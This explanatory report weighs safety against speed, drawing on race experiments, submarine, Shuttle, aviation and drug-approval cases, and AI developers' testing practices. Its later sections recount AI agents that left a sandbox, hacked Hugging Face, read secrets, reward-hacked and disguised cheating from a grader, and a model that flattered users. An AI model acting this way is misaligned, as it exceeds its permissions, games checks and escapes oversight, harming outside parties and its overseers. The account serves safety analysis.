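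Although their averages were similar, people and models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it followed the theory much more closely than people did. People also varied far more from one another than copies of any one model did. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns. The human players' races included all eleven, while nearly all of the Claude models' races fell into two.

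Instructions had a much larger effect than the state of the race. Pham and colleagues gave the models descriptions of the company's executive that ranged from cautious to bold about taking risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a developer let an AI model make such decisions, a sentence in its instructions could affect them more than the danger itself.

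But the models may not have fully understood the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. The researchers did not report the same check for the seven models in the main comparison.

They also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. In most of the formal models, danger rises with the number of competitors. Neither rate rose steadily here, but adding companies also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions, so these races don't isolate the effect of the number of competitors.

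### Simulation games

Simulation games are more realistic but offer much less control. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising, in which usually four teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A game lasts four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked.

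That length limits what anyone can measure. Comparing two sets of rules over 50 games each would take about 450 hours of play, and one persuasive player can change a game's outcome. Games can also end very differently. In one tabletop exercise based on the AI Futures Project's work, a cautious US government led an international pause and humanity kept control easily. In another, China was the cautious power and had less leverage, and the AIs won. Two games cannot establish that American leadership made the difference, but they raise the question of who is in a position to propose a common rule, which the models of identical developers leave out.

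### Where people depart from the formal models

Real players differ most from the models in how they respond to the level of danger. In the four-strategy model, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% almost eliminates Unsafe play, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a high enough risk stops firms from racing constantly. Real players did not react to the increase. Kassab and Xie cite an experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) in which patent racers also responded less to the numbers in the game than theory predicts. Warnings that the risk is higher than people thought may therefore slow a race less than the models imply.

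Openness also restrained players less than it does firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can sustain restraint if each quickly sees what the other is doing. The players saw their opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, yet still chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that a single Unsafe move could decide who won a prize worth far more than all the round payments together, which left little time to punish the move. Inspectors would also have little time to respond if a short sprint were enough to win the race for transformative AI.

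The experiment provides a numerical estimate of how rivals respond when one player holds back, which the formal models lack. Those models differ on whether a rival would slow down or speed up. In the experiment, players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so. For a player who would choose Unsafe 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move, the main estimate implies a fall to about 50% after a Safe move, and the smaller estimate implies a fall to about 58%. If developers behaved similarly, one developer slowing down would achieve more than if rivals ignored it, though many rivals would still race.

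None of these experiments tests the hazard externality, which accounts for a large part of the danger in Gan's model. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a player who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would show whether people take more care when someone else shares the loss, or less care because they bear only part of it.

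## What other high-risk industries show

Managers who build submarines, spacecraft and airliners, and officials who approve new medicines, choose between care and speed with real lives at stake. Investigators have reconstructed many of these choices in detail. Unlike the race experiments, their findings show how a deadline can change an engineering decision. They also show what it takes to keep a strict standard in force for decades.

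### Submarines that need a certificate to dive

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told the US Congress what the Navy thinks went wrong. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested only 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, because the work was not allowed to delay the vessel. They found 14% of these joints substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 weak joints. At least one probably failed at depth and flooded the engine room.

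Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow programme. It certifies that a submarine will keep water out and can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For the parts of the submarine it covers, SUBSAFE governs design, materials, construction and testing, and workers must sign a record of each job. The Navy will not certify a submarine without those records, however well the work was done. A submarine needs one approval before sea trials and another before unrestricted operations, and any later work on the covered parts must return them to a fully certified condition.

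The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule presents the case for certification, but a technical authority and a safety office must also agree. Both are organizationally independent of the manager, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Only the technical authority can approve a departure from the standard. This is the threshold version of quality first, and the manager who has to meet the deadline cannot lower the threshold.

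Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, reports that no certified submarine was lost in its first 50 years. SUBSAFE probably does not explain the whole improvement, because the earlier losses involved older kinds of submarine and accidents of every type. Even so, the record of certified submarines is strong evidence that a military service can keep a strict safety standard and still send its submarines to sea.

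Reviews in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and staff who had started to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had already made the safety office independent by then. Yearly training now includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and many designers and senior managers go to sea on trials of the submarines they build. Sullivan still worried in 2003 that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to check the work.

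### Nearly faultless software and its price

NASA's Space Shuttle (1981–2011) could not fly without its software. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes the 260 people who maintained it. They did about a third of their work before anyone wrote code. The specification for one 6,366-line change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, ran to 2,500 pages. Programmers and testers reported to different bosses and competed to find errors. Together they found 85% of errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before delivery to NASA.

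The group treated each error as a sign that others might exist. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), staff removed the fault, identified its cause, corrected the weakness that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. In one case, a rounding error stopped the Shuttle's robot arm in a training simulation. The programmers found eight other places with the same kind of calculation. Seven were harmless, but the eighth could have cut off communication with the ground at a critical time.

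Fishman calls the software "bug-free" and reports that the last three 420,000-line versions had one error each. But Orr (2015), who worked on the project, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* that the software still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when NASA lost the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. That is roughly one error per 1,400 lines, close to the software engineer Holzmann's rule of thumb of one remaining defect per 1,000 lines after all reviews and tests. One of the Shuttle's errors could have cut off fuel to the steering jets during an emergency, and the Shuttle had flown with it 24 times.

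Engineers found that error in March 1986, while the fleet was grounded after the accident. They used the 32-month pause to search the software for faults like those they already knew, and found several that could have killed a crew. After flights resumed, nobody discovered another error of that severity in software that had already flown. This is unusually direct evidence that a pause can improve safety, although the engineers also had a list of known faults to work from, and the disaster had focused their attention.

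All this was expensive. Fishman puts the group's budget at $35 million a year, or about $83 for each line of the program. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) also counts the test laboratory and other contractors, and puts the total at well over $100 million a year, or at least $250 a line. But most lines stayed the same from year to year. NASA changed about 152,000 lines between 1983 and 1991, so at $100 million a year, each changed line cost about $6,000.

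Even this programme came under pressure to cut costs. In the early 1990s the Shuttle's managers planned to drop a team of outside checkers who cost $3.2 million a year. They argued that the programme's good record, which the checkers had helped produce, showed the software process was mature enough to do without them. The council's committee objected that the process was not adequate without independent checks, and NASA kept the team.

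Excellent software also did little to protect the crew from faults elsewhere. For one of the last flights, NASA's risk model put the chance of losing the Shuttle at 1 in 90, and the chance that a software error would destroy it during ascent at 1 in 4,400. Software errors during ascent therefore accounted for only about 2% of the estimated risk.

### How launch dates reached the engineers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the nine flights of 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. Flights were so close together that NASA held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in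 orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the commission that NASA did not consider this acceptable and asked the company to reassess its data. The data suggested but did not prove that cold had caused the damage. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed the advice, while their engineers continued to object. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to show that it was safe. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they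 had known all the facts.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. A demanding schedule, a request to reconsider and a failure to pass on bad news were enough for it to go ahead.

NASA had handled another late warning well 17 months earlier. According to Orr, a hardware test hours before a launch in August 1984 confirmed that a timing fault in the software could prevent the boosters from separating properly. NASA halted the preparations and flew two days late with corrected software. Standards are easiest to keep when, as in this case, the evidence is clear and the problem is easy to fix. The O-ring data, by contrast, were ambiguous, and a real repair meant redesigning the joint.

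In 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing of the Shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing the seven astronauts aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had staked its credibility with the White House and Congress on launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. When delays used up the spare time, managers kept the date, which meant 10 flights in less than 16 months. They cut some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and planned extra shifts.

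In October 2002, foam came off the same part of the fuel tank that later shed the piece that hit Columbia. Managers had always classified such a loss as an "in-flight anomaly". This time they called it an "action", a less serious category, and the deadline for finding the cause slipped until after Columbia's flight. The new classification allowed the next two flights to go ahead without anyone having to explain the foam loss or declare the foam safe.

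Senior managers told the board there had been no undue pressure, while staff said there had. The board found that the evidence supported the staff. NASA had also cut the Shuttle's budget and workforce by more than 40% in a decade, but the board saw "no straightforward answer" to whether the budgets had threatened safety.

Before both accidents, managers took past survival as evidence of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, put the chance of failure at around 1% per flight. At that rate, there was a 79% chance that all 24 of NASA's shuttle flights before Challenger would succeed. Their success was therefore only weak evidence that the risk was negligible rather than 1%, and the same is true of a run of AI models that cause no disaster.

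### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Boeing, the pressure came from its competitor Airbus, which announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines in December 2010. Boeing had been considering an entirely new airliner, but in 2011, with a major American customer about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, it chose the faster and cheaper option of fitting new engines to the 737. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

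Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the new model, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. In a September 2020 report, the US House transportation committee found that the goal of avoiding simulator training discouraged Boeing from presenting MCAS as an important new function. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The promise therefore affected what regulators and pilots knew about a safety-critical system.

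A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, and 189 people died. Analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing's direct costs came to about $20 billion.

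Boeing's managers fixed the training requirement early, as a condition of selling the aircraft, and engineers had to fit their decisions around it. The company had not set out to trade lives for money, but this is how a cost-first policy works in practice, and it can look reasonable at every step.

### Cheap missions that could afford to fail

Famous disasters are a biased sample. Investigators study schedules closely after a crash but rarely after a success, so these cases cannot show how often schedule pressure leads to disaster. A fair test has to include projects that succeeded under pressure. Many Shuttle flights launched under pressure and returned safely, and the Columbia board accepted that ambitious schedules are often a sign of a healthy organization.

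Caution also costs money. The congressional auditor GAO reported that NASA, which had originally planned up to 60 Shuttle flights a year, lowered its planned maximum to 16 after Challenger, and that the average cost of a flight rose dramatically as the number of flights fell. From 1992 NASA's new head, Daniel Goldin, tried the opposite approach with robotic spacecraft, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". Cook, a blogger on mathematics and software, relays Goldin's reasoning that NASA would get more done for the same money if it flew more missions and accepted that some would fail.

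According to Howard McCurdy's history of the programme, *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001), 10 of 16 missions succeeded, and all 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn. If a careful mission always succeeded and produced science as valuable as that of a successful cheap mission, the cheap approach would be better value whenever a cheap mission cost less than 62.5% (10/16) as much as a careful one. The cheap missions easily met that condition, although a large spacecraft such as Cassini can do science that no small one could.

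Four of the six failures came in 1999, including the loss of two spacecraft sent to Mars. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because one team's software gave thruster data in imperial units while the navigators expected metric ones. The Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent. Engineers could never be sure why, because its designers had saved money by leaving out a transmitter link for that phase. A review led by the former aerospace executive Thomas Young found that the Mars projects were underfunded by at least 30%. Their budget, launch date, rocket and scientific goals were all fixed, so managers could reduce only testing and safety margins.

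Goldin's approach was still defensible, because the missions carried no crew and NASA lost only one spacecraft in each failure. It could lose six and spend the savings on more missions. That makes "faster, better, cheaper" a good model for AI products whose failures are small and separate, but not for systems that could cause a permanent disaster.

### Deaths from late and early drug approval

Drug regulators choose between care and speed many times a year, and people die both when they approve a dangerous drug and when they delay a good one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Congress tightened the rules in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for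 better evidence that it was safe. Her decision is one of the clearest successes of a quality-first policy.

In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Dale Gieringer estimated that, compared with regulation in other countries, the FDA's stricter approach saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives per decade, while its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. The Cato Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, published the paper, and the width of the second range shows how uncertain the calculation is. But the delays were real. Beta blockers, for example, reached many American heart patients years after they reached European patients.

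Approving a drug too quickly can also harm people. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The FDA has also worked to review deadlines since 1992, so researchers can study how a deadline affects a whole set of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The study is still better evidence about deadlines than any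 single accident, because it includes decisions that turned out well.

Officials notice the harm from approving a dangerous drug more easily than the harm from delaying a useful one. A patient harmed by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, and Congress can ask who signed the approval. When patients die waiting for a drug, their deaths are attributed to the disease, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Regulators therefore have a personal reason to delay. The deaths in Bostrom's timing models are similarly hard to attribute to delay, which is a reason to count them explicitly.

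AI companies have the opposite bias to the FDA's, towards releasing too early. When a release is delayed, managers see the lost revenue and customers within weeks, while the danger from an early release may stay invisible until it is too late. An AI regulator modelled on the FDA might be too slow, but developers left to themselves would not necessarily get the timing right either.

### Is quality cheaper early?

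If building quality in from the start saved money overall, much of the conflict between quality and cost would disappear. Members of IBM's Shuttle team say in *Shuttle Primary Computer System* that preventing problems costs less than correcting them, but that people under schedule pressure tend to write software quickly and repair it later. The software engineer John Munson told Fishman that 80% of the cost of ordinary software comes after programmers first write it. Some of that money pays for new features, so more care at the start could avoid only part of the later cost.

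NASA's spare parts are a clearer example. The agency postponed $11.2 million of purchases in 1986 to stay within its budget. The commission calculated that the delay would cost $11.2 million in 1987 and another $21.6 million in 1988, or about three dollars later for each dollar saved. In other cases the ratio reached seven to one. Meanwhile, Challenger needed roughly 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other Shuttles, which doubled the work and created new chances to damage both spacecraft.

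The common belief that late repairs always cost many times more has weaker support in software. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects and found that errors did not consistently take longer to correct when developers dealt with them later. Most of these teams followed a disciplined process, so the result may not hold for careless ones.

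The risk of repairing a fault late depends on whether the repair is still possible and how much harm the fault does first. A company can correct an ordinary program overnight. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed its software to compare the aircraft's two existing sensors. The same change would have cost far less before the crashes, even if Boeing had also had to pay for simulator training. But a company does not know in advance which precaution it will need. Under the expected-loss rule, a $1 billion precaution that would prevent a $20 billion loss pays for itself only when the chance of that loss is above 5%. If the chance is lower, the precaution is justified only if the company also counts the passengers' lives.

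In a comment on the online essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an engineer with long experience of large cloud-computing systems wrote that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last. The engineer said these improvements also slow development and mean abandoning some features. A developer therefore cannot assume that safety work will pay for itself, especially at the level of reliability needed when failure could be catastrophic.

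### What carries over to AI

The same essay, published in 2026, is a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. In 2021 Achiam said people worried about extinction from AI were making a serious mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He later called for a written specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how an AI system should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, is an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe to the sun.

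According to Byrnes, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device must do and what conditions it must survive. They understand the device well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. When they test it, they compare their measurements with those predictions, because a mismatch can reveal a problem even when the device passes.

Byrnes argues that this method fails at its first step for an AI able to found and run a company by itself. An engineer can state how much a bridge may sway, but nobody could have written instructions in 1994 for everything Amazon would later do, since businesses such as modern cloud computing did not yet exist. Much of such an AI's value would come from doing things that no specification describes.

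One answer is to specify only what the system must never do. Another commenter pointed to the methods of Nancy Leveson, an expert on industrial accidents, in which engineers list the unacceptable outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. SUBSAFE is similar, since it defines flooding as the outcome to prevent and doesn't cover other aspects of the voyage. But the Navy knew how water gets into a submarine, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a superhuman AI could escape control. Byrnes adds that a capable AI would find loopholes in a list of prohibitions if it followed only their wording. An AI that reliably followed their spirit would not need a long list. Engineers also did not know beforehand that the O-rings would be the part to fail, and Arbital concludes from this that a careful AI project has to strengthen everything, which is costly.

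A more modest proposal in the comments is to make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replies that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a dry indoor track and still crash in cold rain. Today's developers write long specifications for their chatbots, with some success, but the worry is about AI working in untested conditions.

More testing may not close that gap. The National Research Council noted in 1996 that testing alone could not show that Shuttle software fails less than once in ten million hours, because a single computer would have to run for more than 1,100 years. An AI developer can reach ten million hours by running a million copies for ten hours each. However, those hours are evidence of reliability only if the test resembles real use, and some models can already distinguish tests from real use.

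Many copies of an AI could also provide redundancy. If three independent monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, all three will miss only one in a million. But identical systems can fail together. In a Space Shuttle training simulation in September 1981, all four main computers froze at once because they ran the same faulty software. A fifth computer, with different software, took over. Copies of one AI model also share their faults, so an AI developer would need monitors that differ from the system they watch.

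AI also lacks a long record of failures. The Navy had lost 16 submarines before it created SUBSAFE, and the Shuttle group had almost 20 years of recorded errors from one program with one customer. The group's largest yearly update in the period to 1991 changed 32,000 lines, about 8% of the code. But training a new AI model can change behaviour across the whole system at once, and a system that keeps learning in use would change after passing its tests. The nearest equivalent to SUBSAFE's rule on later work would be to retest the system after every significant change, which is possible but slow.

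Many of the organizational practices do not require a complete specification. A developer can give people who are independent of the release schedule the power to stop a launch, insist on written evidence, and forbid reclassifying a known problem to meet a deadline. It can also search for similar faults after each incident and leave time to test a finished system before using it. Byrnes considers engineering of this quality the minimum for AI that has to work on the first critical attempt. He doubts that any AI company yet has the ability, culture, or time to do it.

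## Testing under release deadlines at AI developers

Byrnes's doubt about time is hard to check because frontier developers seldom publish how long they test a model before release. Most of the evidence comes from a few company statements, leaked messages and former employees. The fullest record concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another firm's computers, weeks after its staff had seen the first warning signs.

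### Testing times and the pace of releases

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had spent more than six months making the model safer before release. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that managers had planned the launch party before they knew the results. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team could complete the tests in a week, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.

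In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to test its models, down from months. One person had less than a week to test o3, a model trained to reason at length. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

Comparing six months with a few days overstates how much testing time has fallen, because GPT-4's six months included retraining the model to behave better, while the later figures cover only testing. Automation can also let testers run more tests in a day, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because people need time to notice something odd and follow it up. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

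Releases have meanwhile come faster. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and had released GPT-5.6 Sol by the following August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If every number in between was a release, OpenAI released a new version about every two months. By late September 2026 it had developed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided to hold back.

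The Indian Express reports that David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of one every three and a half months. Testing each model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would have taken six years if done one at a time. To give each model that long without slowing its launches, OpenAI would have needed enough staff to test several models at once.

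None of this proves that shorter testing makes models more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. A similar comparison isn't possible for frontier models because there are too few of them and no agreed way to count their failures, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

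The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026, in an investigation reprinted by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the breach to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

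The breach came out of tests of how well the models could hack. OpenAI's *Technical Report* explains that the company ran them in a "sandbox", an environment cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Each test used agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves. The main events were these:

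- 26 May: Agents reached the open internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed at the time, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were exchanging messages and moving through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports.
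- 4 and 5 July: The agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, closed the weaknesses it knew about and later rebuilt the service. The company then restarted the hacking tests.
- 8 to 13 July: Agents reached the internet again and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.
- 16 and 17 July: Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
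- 19 to 21 July: Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its report on the incident.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

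In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand the importance of the agents' messages, although another team had first seen some of this activity in late May, forty days before the incident. As before the Challenger launch, the decision-makers lacked a warning that colleagues already had. OpenAI's technical report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post says "should have".

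OpenAI also had monitoring that it did not use on these tests. The monitoring checks the reasoning that a model writes down as it works for signs of misbehaviour, and it covered many of the largest training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The July version might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. But the estimate supports the two employees, who had complained about monitoring in particular.

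### Did haste cause the breach?

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) blames a greedy company that raced ahead. The best evidence for this view is the e-mail in which executives gave the release schedule as the reason for pressing on. Such direct evidence is unusual. After the Shuttle accidents, investigators mostly had to infer the effect of a deadline from what managers did.

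The link between that schedule and this breach is weaker than it first appears. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. It is also unclear from the Times's account whether the two employees were writing about these tests. Even without a launch date, though, a company can hurry its research, because each prototype helps it build the next product.

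OpenAI attributes much of the problem to training. In one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for hidden files and ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. A model trained this way is more likely to attack anything that prevents it from getting a good score.

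The tests then gave the agents strong reasons to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, so a stuck agent could keep trying riskier methods. According to METR and Redwood, the agents spent most of their effort making their cheating look legitimate to the automatic marker. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked.

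An extra month before release would have corrected this training only if someone had used the time to examine it. OpenAI found the rise in cheating by reviewing the training run afterwards, so the evidence was already there. It is not known whether anyone skipped such a review earlier to save time.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar failures, in which their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. This is evidence against blaming OpenAI's managers alone. Haste could still be a cause, because all four companies compete with one another and may be hurrying for the same reason.

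OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, about a dozen by late September. In some, its models attacked or tried to attack US government websites. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the Times that this was partly "an OpenAI-specific problem" of poor security and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better. The count is a poor measure of safety, because a company that runs more tests, searches its records more thoroughly or reports more openly will disclose more incidents than an equally careless rival.

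The reasons for the decision of 27 June would reveal most about the role of haste, but they are still secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The staff on call may have feared delaying a release, or they may just as well have thought the activity harmless, since the agents' job was to hack. OpenAI itself first saw the incident as a security problem and only later understood that the models had turned to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

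The tests therefore probably went unmonitored partly because the company was in a hurry. The agents behaved as they did because of their training and because they were given impossible tasks. Better monitoring might have prevented the breach without changing the release schedule. It would mostly have required more money and chips, although using more chips for a test can also delay other work.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had slowed some of its development. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI accepted stricter controls and slower research after the breach. Slowing down gave the company time to build new safeguards, but in September the first of these failed too, and OpenAI's latest model got onto the internet.

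### The case for learning from use

OpenAI defends its general approach, iterative deployment, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company once expected transformative AI to arrive in a single leap, in which case extreme caution with early systems would have been good practice for that moment. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, so it thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

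The argument for testing through a limited release is strongest for rare faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If it releases the model to a small group of users who hold ten million conversations, the fault will appear about ten times. Real users also ask questions that no tester would invent, and a model cannot correctly classify their requests as tests.

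Small steps also limit the harm from each mistake. If a developer releases a model every two months, schools, hospitals and security teams face two months of new abilities at a time, rather than the two years' worth they would face if it continued its research for two years without a release. Outsiders can study each system while it is still weak enough to control, and governments can write rules for products they have seen.

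An update to GPT-4o shows how quickly a developer can respond to a fault found after release. In April 2025 the new version began flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw it three days after completing the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. Real use then confirmed a fault that a more cautious company might have investigated before release.

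The Hugging Face breach can be read in the same way. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and both companies survived it. Since then OpenAI has required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Years of discussion had not produced these changes. Yet the breach happened before any release of the main model, so releasing in small steps gave no protection against it. Iterative deployment assumes that a developer can keep a model under control until releasing it.

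### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw its safety reports. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

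Robinson objects to a method that relies on solving problems as they arise. He argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). Those failures were tolerable while they were small, but the harm from each one grows as models become more capable, and people could not reverse a complete loss of control. Current tests also cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after release. Robinson concludes that developers now need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Bloomberg, quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

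Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him asking for two changes. He wants AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep one person's error from causing a disaster. He also wants scientists to find out how to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

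OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It is also working with more outside evaluators and trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

The two sides disagree about whether a survivable failure will always come before an unsurvivable one. No past incident can settle this, because every failure so far has been survivable, but the Hugging Face case is relevant to whether a developer would heed such a warning. OpenAI had signs of trouble on 26 May, 27 June and 4 July, and the tests continued after each. A company can learn from its mistakes only if the people who see them can stop the work, so the continued testing weakens the case for iterative deployment more than the breach itself does.

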